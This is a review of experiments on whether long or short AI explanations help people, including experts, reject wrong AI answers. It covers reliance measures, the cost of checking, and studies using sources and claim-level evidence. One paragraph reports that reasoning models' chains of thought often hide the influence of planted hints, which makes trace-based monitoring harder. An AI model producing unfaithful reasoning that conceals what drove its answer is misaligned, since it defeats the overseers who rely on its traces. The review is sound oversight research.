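# Elaborate or terse AI justifications: which help domain experts catch errors?

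## What counts as better oversight, and how experiments measure it

A doctor asks an AI system what is wrong with a patient. The system may return only the name of a disease, or it may add a page of reasons: the symptoms that fit, the blood results that make other diseases less likely, a passage from a guideline, a highlighted patch on a scan. A justification is whatever the system shows in support of its answer. An elaborate justification gives many reasons or steps, and a terse one gives the answer with a line of support or none. Some of the diagnoses will be wrong, and the doctor has to decide whether to act on each one. Which kind of justification makes the doctor, or a lawyer or other expert in the same position, more likely to reject the wrong answers?

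An elaborate justification gives experts more places to notice a mistake, but also more material that might persuade them to accept a wrong answer.

Much regulation assumes that experts notice AI errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, and measures its effectiveness by how much less frequent and severe harm becomes. At a minimum, a person takes over when the system fails. A stricter standard requires the person to spot bad outputs and override them. The strictest requires the person and system together to outperform either alone, which means the person must also leave good outputs unchanged.

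An AI system's accuracy does not determine how well a person will do with its help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, a 2023 language model, scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Experiments therefore have to measure what the person does with the AI's answer.

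### Four things that "richer" can mean

Suppose the one-line answer is "pneumonia". A longer answer might only add words, such as a paragraph on what pneumonia is and how common it is, with nothing new about this patient. It might add steps, leading from the fever to the white-cell count to the shadow on the X-ray to the conclusion, and any of these steps could be wrong. It might add alternatives, such as heart failure and a clot in the lung, and indicate how likely each is. Or it might add evidence to check, such as a link to the guideline or a mark on the X-ray that the doctor can compare with the image.

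In everyday use, chatbot answers that claim outside support usually give the reader no direct way to look at it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied records of real conversations between people and chatbots. Among 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the chatbot's answers invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address.

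The difference matters because it affects how much time and effort a person needs to check an AI answer. A link or a marked region can make checking easier, while extra paragraphs can make it harder. According to one leading account, justifications help when they make checking easier. An experiment that compares one line with a full page usually changes several of these things at once, so a difference in how the two groups behave does not by itself show which change was responsible.

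### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) takes this distinction from the automation researchers Lee and See. (XAI is short for explainable AI, the field that builds justifications.) Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording whether a doctor followed the system's answer. A doctor with a full waiting room may follow a system despite distrusting it, and another may think highly of the system but still regularly overrule it.

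Questionnaires are a weak substitute for watching what people do. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude from a review of user studies that neither satisfaction nor self-reported confidence is a sufficient measure of appropriate reliance. In one of the experiments they reviewed, people who searched with a language model reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate. They also distinguish doubting an answer from checking it. A person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error, and a record of final decisions doesn't show whether the person doubted or checked.

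Overreliance means accepting AI answers that are wrong. The error-catching rate is the share of wrong AI answers that the person rejects, so an expert who accepts 40% of the wrong answers has an error-catching rate of 60%. A false alarm is the opposite mistake: the person rejects an AI answer, or flags a step in its reasoning, that was in fact correct. (The literature is not uniform on this last term. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use "false alarm" for following wrong advice.)

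Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Psychologists described it in aviation and healthcare well before current AI systems. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a radiologist treats a harmless spot as a tumour because the software marked it. In an error of omission, the radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing. Experiments in which people accept or reject a stated answer mostly measure errors of commission.

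Writers often conflate overreliance with automation bias. Overreliance is measured by counting how often people accept wrong AI output, while automation bias is a tendency to disregard evidence against that output. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis that nobody could have recognised as wrong from the file has over-relied, but shows no sign of bias, because the file contained no evidence against it. The distinction affects the remedy, since a better justification might supply missing evidence but do little for someone who disregards the evidence already in view.

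### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Error-catching alone is a poor measure of oversight, because an expert who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that tests of AI use must measure both catching errors and leaving correct output alone. Overall accuracy is the natural way to combine the two, and also the most common measure. It is the share of all cases in which the expert accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured over- or under-reliance, and 16 reported accuracy.

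Accuracy can hide how well an expert catches errors, as an invented example shows. An AI system gets 80 of 100 answers right. When its output is terse, the expert accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. When it is elaborate, the expert accepts 95% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. The last two columns of the table keep the same expert and acceptance rates, but the AI system now gets 40 of 100 answers right.

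| | Terse, 80 right | Elaborate, 80 right | Terse, 40 right | Elaborate, 40 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 76 | 32 | 38 |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 16 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong answers rejected (errors caught) | 12 | 9 | 36 | 27 |
| Wrong answers accepted (errors missed) | 8 | 11 | 24 | 33 |
| Overall accuracy | 76% | 85% | 68% | 65% |
| Error-catching rate | 60% | 45% | 60% | 45% |
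| Discrimination | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points |

With the better AI system, elaborate output raises accuracy from 76% to 85%, but the expert also misses 11 errors instead of 8. The whole gain comes from fewer false alarms, yet a study that reported only accuracy would recommend elaborate output. Discrimination, meaning how well a person separates right from wrong answers, is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. It stays at 40 points (80 minus 40, then 95 minus 55). We would expect this pattern if the page of reasons persuaded the expert to accept another 15 of every 100 answers, whether or not the AI was right.

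With the weaker AI system, the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy from 68% to 65%. If *p* is the share of AI answers that are right, the change in accuracy is *p* times the rise in acceptance of right answers, minus (1 − *p*) times the rise in acceptance of wrong ones. When both rise by 15 points, the change is 15 × (2*p* − 1), which is +9 points at *p* = 0.8, zero at *p* = 0.5 and −3 points at *p* = 0.4. So a justification that only makes people accept right and wrong answers equally more often will look like an improvement whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

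Accuracy also treats every mistake as equally bad. In the 80-right case, elaborate output removes 12 false alarms but adds 3 missed errors. If a missed error does more than four times the harm of a false alarm, elaborate output is the worse choice despite its 85% accuracy. A ratio above four seems plausible when a missed error means a missed brain bleed and a false alarm means a second look at a scan.

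*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates these effects by applying signal detection theory, an established framework in psychology, to oversight. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, how well people can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, how ready they are to report an error given the same evidence. Berger and colleagues use the same tools to show that accepting AI outputs more readily can raise accuracy even when people are poor at telling which outputs are wrong, provided the AI is more accurate than they are.

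Their measure of sensitivity, *d*′, can differ from simple subtraction because it converts each acceptance rate to a position on a bell curve before taking the difference. This makes a rise from 80% to 95% count for more than a rise from 40% to 55%. On that scale the invented expert improves, from about 1.1 to about 1.5. Whether elaborate output "helped discrimination" therefore depends partly on an assumption about the shape of the curves. The safest practice is to publish both acceptance rates, so that readers can calculate either measure.

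*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines another measure, "false trust", as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It has a different denominator from overreliance, and it varies with the quality of the AI. The invented expert with terse output has a false-trust rate of 11% with the better system (8 of 72 accepted answers) and 43% with the weaker one (24 of 56), despite behaving the same way with both.

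### The usual experiment

Researchers give participants a series of cases with AI answers, some right and some wrong. They randomly assign each participant to one form of output, so that, apart from chance, the groups differ only in what they see. They then compare how often each group accepts right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues divided their participants among five forms: the answer alone, the answer with the text the model produced while working, a summary of that text, a case for the answer written afterwards, and a two-sided explanation, which gives arguments for and against the answer. Every participant judged eight science and mathematics problems, half of which the AI had answered incorrectly. The researchers chose that proportion because participants who accept every answer from a near-perfect system appear to have good judgment.

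They also picked problems that participants could follow but probably not solve, so that they would depend on the explanation. This isolates the effect of the text well, but specialists differ from these participants because they can often check the answer from their own knowledge.

Experiments use either planted or natural errors. Planting errors lets researchers show every group the same mistake. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), for example, both forms of AI help pointed to the same wrong legal provision, and only the presentation differed. Planted errors can be too crude to fool anyone, so *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used mistakes of the sort an AI might make by misreading a task or overgeneralising, and left two of the five tasks free of errors. Natural errors are those a real model makes, and researchers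 present them with the justification the model produced. They are more realistic but harder to control, since the model may fail mainly on the cases that people also find hard.

The proportion of AI answers that are wrong also varies between studies. In the main task of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) made six of thirty AI answers wrong, whereas Palod and colleagues made half wrong. By the arithmetic above, two studies with different proportions of errors could find identical behaviour but report opposite effects on accuracy.

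To measure what an AI's reasons add, an experiment needs an answer-only control, a group that sees the AI's answer without the reasons. Suppose doctors without AI diagnose 70% of cases correctly, and doctors who see an AI answer with a page of reasons diagnose 80% correctly. The answer alone could account for the improvement. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that on similar tasks, access to an AI prediction tends to raise accuracy substantially over people working alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compares three groups, one without AI, one with the prediction alone, and one with the prediction and an explanation.

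Even then, a difference might come from the mere presence of something that looks like an explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) controls for this with a kind of placebo, showing one group images whose highlighting carried no information about the model's decision. Such controls would also be useful for written justifications, where length alone might persuade.

Many researchers also ask participants for their own answer before showing the AI's. If a doctor already thought "pneumonia" and the AI agrees, researchers can't tell from the doctor's acceptance whether she relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. They learn more from disagreements, where they can measure how often people who started out wrong switch to a right AI answer, and how often people who started out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Of the 22 experiments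 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 worked this way. The design is less realistic, because people who have just committed to an answer may defend it, whereas in many workplaces the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI. There is therefore much less evidence on doctors and lawyers than the size of the literature suggests.

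### Reasoning traces and faithfulness

Many current models produce step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A justification is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives an example of an unfaithful trace, in which a misleading hint changes the model's answer but the trace shows no sign of the hint's influence. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), earlier tests found that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes) mention their use of such hints less than 20% of the time. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat readable text and faithful text as separate conditions for overseeing a model through its trace. They report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind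 have all disclosed growing difficulty in monitoring their newest models this way. How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A doctor can use a marked region on an X-ray even if it played no part in the model's answer, because the doctor can examine the X-ray directly. Someone who wants to know whether the model took a shortcut or followed a planted hint may have little evidence besides the trace.

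## Teamwork experiments on explanations and the cost of checking

In most of the several experiments where explaining an AI system's recommendations seemed to improve people's decisions, the AI was far more accurate than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. The participants could have achieved that improvement by agreeing with the AI more often, and they would have done better still by always agreeing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gathered eight results of this kind in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, and in all eight the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together.

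### People paired with an equally accurate AI

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well, so that people would gain little by blindly agreeing with the AI. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. These questions test logic and need no legal knowledge. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers for the main experiment, and about 100 completed each version of each task.

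One group worked without AI, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw reasons, either highlighted words or phrases in a review or an argument of at most two sentences for an LSAT answer. Some of these groups saw reasons only for the AI's first choice. Others also saw a case for its second choice, which is close to a two-sided explanation. In an adaptive version, the case for the second choice appeared only when the AI's confidence was low.

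On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they scored 89%, higher than either people or the AI alone. When highlights for the AI's answer were added, they scored 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. No form of explanation led to significantly better results than showing just the AI's answer and confidence on any of the three tasks.

Showing people the AI's reasons, rather than only its confidence, made little difference on average because two opposite effects offset each other. People who saw reasons did a little better when the AI was right, but worse on the beer reviews and the LSAT when it was wrong. The reasons mostly made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

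The book reviews were an exception. Giving reasons for the AI's first choice raised participants' accuracy by 5% on the reviews it got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to see, so participants learned to rely on it less. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked, 30% of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering LSAT questions. But participants found out after every review whether they had been right. A doctor may wait weeks to learn that a diagnosis was wrong, or never learn it, so this result may not hold in clinics.

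Better explanations did not make participants more accurate. For the reviews, one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand. Among participants judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw this version found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The adaptive version made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, but this did not raise their overall accuracy either. Some of the AI's mistakes came with high confidence, and people who rightly doubted an answer still had to find the correct one.

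The experiment was a demanding test of elaborate justifications because the terse version included a confidence figure, which helps indicate when the AI is likely to be wrong. It tested what reasons add to an answer with a confidence figure, rather than to a bare answer. The elaborate versions were also short by today's standards.

Only 17 people in the sample of descriptions, 5% of those who saw the AI's explanations, mentioned using them to check whether its reasoning was sound. The share was 2% on the LSAT questions. Bansal and colleagues thought this might be because checking an argument about a hard logic question takes a lot of work.

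### The price of a check

Vasconcelos and colleagues built on this idea, theorizing that people who accept wrong answers are often making a reasonable choice about effort. If reading and testing an argument takes as long as answering the question, the argument saves no work, and a busy person will either ignore it or accept the answer unchecked. They suggest that in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, judging a review was so easy that highlights saved almost no effort, while the LSAT arguments were too complicated to save any.

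Vasconcelos and colleagues set out the theory in words, but its core fits into an inequality. Let *c* be the cost of checking the AI's answer, *q* the chance that the answer is wrong, and *b* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, with effort and money measured in the same units. Checking is worth it when

*c* < *q* × *b*

Without an explanation, the only way to check an answer may be to do the whole task, at a cost *d*. An explanation then changes what a person does when it brings the cost of checking down from above *q* × *b* to below it:

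*c* < *q* × *b* < *d*

(This leaves out the work of finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, which makes checking somewhat less attractive.)

Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking then gains 10 cents on average, so people will check only if the effort feels like less than 10 cents' worth. If solving a large maze feels like 30 cents' worth, people given only the AI's answer will accept it unchecked. They will check if the AI also draws its route and tracing it feels like 5 cents' worth of effort, but not if the AI describes the route in words and following them feels like 20 cents' worth. If a tiny maze takes only 3 cents' worth of effort to solve, they will check with or without a drawn route.

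Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five maze experiments with 731 crowd workers. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one of them. The AI was right about 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted path leading to it. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

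In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer. The same path written as directions ("left, up, right") did not help at any size. This is some of the clearest evidence that the form of a justification can matter more than its content. To catch the AI's mistake from the written directions, readers had to match each word to a square of the maze.

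The researchers then made the mistakes more obvious. In one version, the path stopped at the wall it should not have crossed. In another, it changed colour after the wall, and the 15 participants who saw this accepted none of the wrong exits. The sample is small, so the zero is a rough estimate, but it suggests that people will not follow an AI when they can see that it is wrong.

In another experiment, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate. By the inequality, a check that gains 10 cents on average at the higher rate gains only a fifth of a cent at the lower one. People also have motives other than money, since highlighted paths helped participants who received a flat fee. The last experiment measured how much participants valued explanations. They could choose between 100 credits for a maze with only the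 AI's suggestion and fewer credits for a maze that also had an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected highlighted paths to reduce overreliance in the 25-by-25 mazes too, but found no clear reduction. They suggest that these mazes may not have been hard enough. Researchers can reconcile the theory with almost any result in this way unless they measure the effort involved beforehand. The pricing experiment comes closest to doing that, but its results complicate the theory. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in the 25-by-25 mazes than in the 10-by-10 ones, even though the path had not clearly reduced overreliance in either. People may value an explanation because it makes the task more comfortable, even if it doesn't help them catch more errors.

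The mazes also differed from most medical and legal cases in that every wrong explanation contained an obvious, local mistake. In a long explanation of a wrong diagnosis, every sentence can be true, and the mistake may be the failure to mention another disease.

Under this inequality, as an AI gets better, *q* falls, and so does the effort that a person can reasonably spend on each check. If the AI in the maze example were wrong one time in fifty, a check would gain only 1 cent on average, so even tracing the highlighted path, at 5 cents, would no longer be worthwhile. For a doctor, higher stakes justify more effort, because *b* includes harm to a patient.

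People also have to guess *q*, and a fluent argument may lower their guess. This would explain why seeing reasons made participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues more willing to accept wrong answers. Written directions did not have this effect in the mazes, but a list of turns is less persuasive than a fluent argument.

### Explanations as a means of verification

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes the stronger claim that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets that person verify the AI's answer. The paper compares good explanations to solutions of certain mathematical puzzles. For example, finding a way to colour a large map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match can take an enormous search, but anyone can confirm a finished colouring by looking at each border once.

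Two of their examples use the same kind of highlighting with opposite results. In one, an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, which is enough for the reader to confirm the answer. In the other, the AI says a film review is positive and highlights a phrase from it praising the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlight shows what influenced the AI, and a reader who looks only at it will be misled.

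Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters little for a single decision, because even a perfectly accurate record of the AI's calculations is useless if the reader cannot test it. They accept that faithful explanations may serve other purposes, such as finding faults in the AI or learning over time what it does badly.

An explanation can also expose a mistake without proving an answer. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan while highlighting a mark outside the lung, which should worry any radiologist. They argue that this seldom helps in practice, because the AI may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, so the reader suspects nothing, or a bad reason for a correct answer, so the reader rejects it. Even a reader who avoids both errors has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

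How much an explanation helps someone verify an answer also depends on the question. A drawn path proves that a maze has a way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit proves very little, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Many diagnoses require a similar comparison. A list of findings that fit pneumonia shows that pneumonia is possible, but the doctor needs to know whether pneumonia fits the findings better than heart failure.

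To support the claim, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let the person check the AI's answer and whether the person and AI together outperformed either alone.

| Type of result in the tally by Fok and Weld | Number |
|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification, and the team beat both person and AI | 5 |
| Explanation did not allow verification, and the team did not beat both | 21 |
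| Explanation did not allow verification, but the team beat both | 3 |

They are not much concerned by the three exceptions at the bottom, because people in those studies did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. The tasks in the five successes included trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and the mazes.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they could see how each study had turned out. In 17 of the 21 failures, the explanation showed which features of the case had influenced the AI, so the tally may be better evidence about that technique than about verification in general. Unlike a meta-analysis, the tally also doesn't weight results by size, so a study that narrowly missed the bar counts the same as one in which the explanation did serious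 harm. The bar is also high, since an explanation could help people catch many more errors and still leave them slightly less accurate than a very good AI.

Their theory does give a reason to expect more from experts than from crowd workers, since verifying an answer takes knowledge of the subject. Acting on the result also takes skill. In one of their examples, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let two people tell every time whether it is right. When it is wrong, each person does the task alone. The person who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with the AI (10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%), and the person who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%. Both catch every AI error, but the less skilled person's decisions are still wrong 45% of the time.

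### Sources, contradictions and evidence on the screen

If verification is what matters, a link to a source should help people more than a paragraph of reasons. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional chatbot. Half the answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so people could rarely rely on what they already knew.

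Explanations mostly raised agreement, as they had in Bansal and colleagues' study, making people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They made people more likely to accept right answers, though by less than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. Both explanations and sources made people feel more confident.

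Readers opened the links only 22–28% of the time, so the benefit cannot come simply from everyone reading the sources. The minority who opened them may have found enough mistakes to lower the average rate of accepting wrong answers. This seems more plausible than the links making answers look more credible, which would explain why people accepted more right answers but should also have led them to accept more wrong ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that seeing sources may also prompt people to think more carefully. The researchers used working links to real pages, whereas chatbots sometimes invent sources or cite pages that do not support what they say.

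Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did this, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw one of these than when they saw a consistent explanation or none. Readers can spot a contradiction without looking anything up. But the evidence is limited, because there were only three such explanations and the researchers did not plant the contradictions. The benefit is also unlikely to last, since a model that writes more coherent text will give readers fewer such clues, even when its answers are wrong.

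Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants agreed with it in 9 of 13 cases. In a second round, the researchers encouraged them to ask follow-up questions, such as requests for a step-by-step explanation, more sources or reasons why the answer might be wrong. Participants kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only 8. Across both rounds, participants gave the right answer 11 times despite a wrong one from the chatbot, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source. These numbers are too small to prove much, but like the larger experiment, they suggest that more text made people surer of what they already thought and that outside evidence sometimes changed their minds.

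Opening a link and finding the relevant passage takes effort. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, reduced this effort by including the evidence in the experiment itself. They asked 208 members of the public to act as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, an AI gave a verdict of true or false and stated its certainty as a percentage, and participants could click to reveal the two documents the AI had used. They then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

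One group saw only the AI's verdict and certainty. Another also saw reasons for the verdict, drawn from the documents. A third saw reasons why the AI was more or less certain, such as a conflict between the two documents. The last two columns of the table follow from the acceptance rates that Warren and colleagues report.

| What participants saw | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Error-catching rate | Discrimination |
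|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 64.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict added | 76.1% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the uncertainty added | 71.4% | 32.1% | 67.9% | 39.3 points |

The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Both acceptance rates were three or four points higher when the AI gave reasons for its verdict, a familiar pattern, and lower when it gave reasons for its uncertainty. The AI's certainty had a much clearer effect, with people accepting 63% of its more certain verdicts and 47% of its less certain ones.

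Among participants who saw only the verdict and certainty, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who also saw reasons. So people treated the reasons partly as a substitute for the evidence. Those who saw reasons still caught about as many errors, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and pointed to particular passages. Relying on reasons this way would be more dangerous if they quoted selectively, as Warren and colleagues warn. The documents in their study were also short. A lawyer given a cited passage from a long court file would have to read much more to check that the AI hadn't omitted something important.

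Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence allowed people to judge the AI's verdicts well whichever explanation they saw. Their experiment cannot establish this, because every group had the evidence, and a group without it might have caught just as many errors. The experiment does show that people will read evidence when it is close at hand. Only 3 of the 208 participants opened no documents, a far better rate of use than for the links that Kim and colleagues provided. However, the tasks also differed in other ways, and fact-checking may have made participants more suspicious.

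### Evidence for each claim, tested with experts

All these experiments used lay people or crowd workers as participants. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration, and could question a chatbot while editing. For one draft, the chatbot's answers linked to passages in the papers, as many commercial tools do. For the other, the researchers' own system, also called PaperTrail, split each answer into separate claims, matched them to claims and evidence in the papers, and listed relevant claims that the answer had left out.

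The scientists trusted the language model less when they used PaperTrail. Their average trust was 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 with ordinary links, a moderate difference (*d* = 0.44 standard deviations). But they edited the drafts no more heavily. On a scale where 1 means the participant left the whole draft unchanged, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links.

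Martin-Boyle and colleagues treat this as a gap between trust and behaviour, and the effort of checking is a plausible explanation. The scientists may have raised their estimate of *q*, the chance of an error, but checking still took time and effort. They found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary links, waited about 90 seconds for each answer to a new question, and had been asked to spend around 20 minutes on each draft. With only 26 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in how much they edited.

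The amount of editing is a poor measure of error-catching in any case. A scientist may leave a draft unchanged because they checked every sentence and found nothing wrong, or because they checked nothing. They may also rewrite half of it for style and keep every factual mistake. To find out whether PaperTrail helped users catch errors, the researchers would have had to count the wrong claims in each draft before and after editing.

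Atomic fact-checking, a method used in medicine, closely resembles PaperTrail. A program breaks a model's answer into single statements and looks up evidence for each one. It might split a recommendation for a cancer patient into separate statements about the stage of the disease, the drug and the dose, each with its own passage from a guideline. This should make checking much easier, because a doctor who doubts only the dose can go straight to the passage about it.

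Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, tested the method in a randomized controlled trial on cancer treatment decisions. Their main finding was that it increased clinicians' trust. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) reports a similar result for UroBot, a chatbot for urologists that shows references and previews of the source text inside its answers. In a test with only ten cases, clinicians rated its answers as easier to verify and more trustworthy than those of ordinary chatbots.

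Neither rise in trust shows how many wrong recommendations the doctors would reject. Claim-by-claim evidence lowered trust among the NASA scientists and raised it among the cancer clinicians. Either change could be an improvement, depending on how often the AI was wrong and whether the experts doubted the answers that were wrong.

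## Experiments that vary the amount of explanation

The teamwork experiments mostly compared an explanation with no explanation. A few other experiments have varied how much explanation people get, and one appears to show that the best length is around 70 words.

### An apparent best length

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 24 professionals from fields such as finance, consulting, healthcare and public administration. Each participant judged 15 answers by the language model GPT-5 as correct or incorrect. The questions were adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess reasoning. One kind of question asks whether a short passage depends on a particular assumption. Each answer consisted of a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes or no, and the researchers planted errors in seven of the 15.

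The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into short, medium and long thirds. The table gives their estimates, with the 95% interval for each error-catching rate. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Length of answer | Right answers accepted | Error-catching rate | 95% interval | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 24.5% | 12.7–42.2% | −4.0 points |
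| Medium | 81.1% | 54.2% | 36.2–71.3% | 35.3 points |
| Long | 79.5% | 30.7% | 16.9–49.1% | 10.2 points |

Participants caught about half of the errors in medium answers, but a quarter in short ones and under a third in long ones. With short answers, they accepted wrong conclusions slightly more often than right ones. Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium answers would do best, partly because an earlier study of note-taking found that people learned more with a moderate amount of AI help than with a lot. They suggest that a medium answer gives readers enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them.

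The intervals are wide. A rough calculation from them, treating the three estimates as independent, suggests that the gap between medium and short answers is probably not due to chance, but that the gap between medium and long answers could be.

A bigger problem is that each question came with an answer of only one length, so the length groups also contained different questions. The seven wrong answers were spread over three groups, an average of two or three per group, so a single obvious mistake could produce most of the peak. If 95% of participants rejected one of three wrong medium answers and 35% rejected each of the other two, the average would be 55%. The statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others, but each group had very few questions.

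The planted errors were also unusual. The researchers reversed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a wrong answer came with a sound argument for the opposite answer. One participant remarked that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A reader can catch such an error just by noticing the contradiction, as with the self-contradicting explanations that Kim and colleagues happened to find. When a real model gets a diagnosis wrong, its reasons usually support the wrong diagnosis, and extra sentences strengthen the case for it.

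Participants missed about 70% of the errors in the long answers, even though those answers contained the most sound reasoning and so should have had an advantage. Perhaps the extra text used up attention, and people skimmed the analysis and accepted the conclusion. Friedman and colleagues did not record reading times, so they could not test this. Their "long" answers were also at most 150 words, and the professionals were judging general logic questions, not questions from their own fields. The experiment is a reason to doubt that more explanation is always better, but it is weak evidence for any particular length.

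### The same answer at three lengths

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of different questions by showing people the same answers at different lengths. Three language models answered multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as high-school physics and world history, or trivia questions. The models got 50% to 63% of them right, and all the errors were the models' own. Each model then wrote up its answers in nine ways, combining three lengths with three levels of stated certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure").

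At the shortest length, people saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", typically nine words long. Short explanations added a reason or two. They typically had 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones had 64 to 115. For a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the long explanation covered the conservation of momentum and why the other options were wrong. The participants were 179 members of the public, who each saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Every question appeared about equally often in each of the nine versions.

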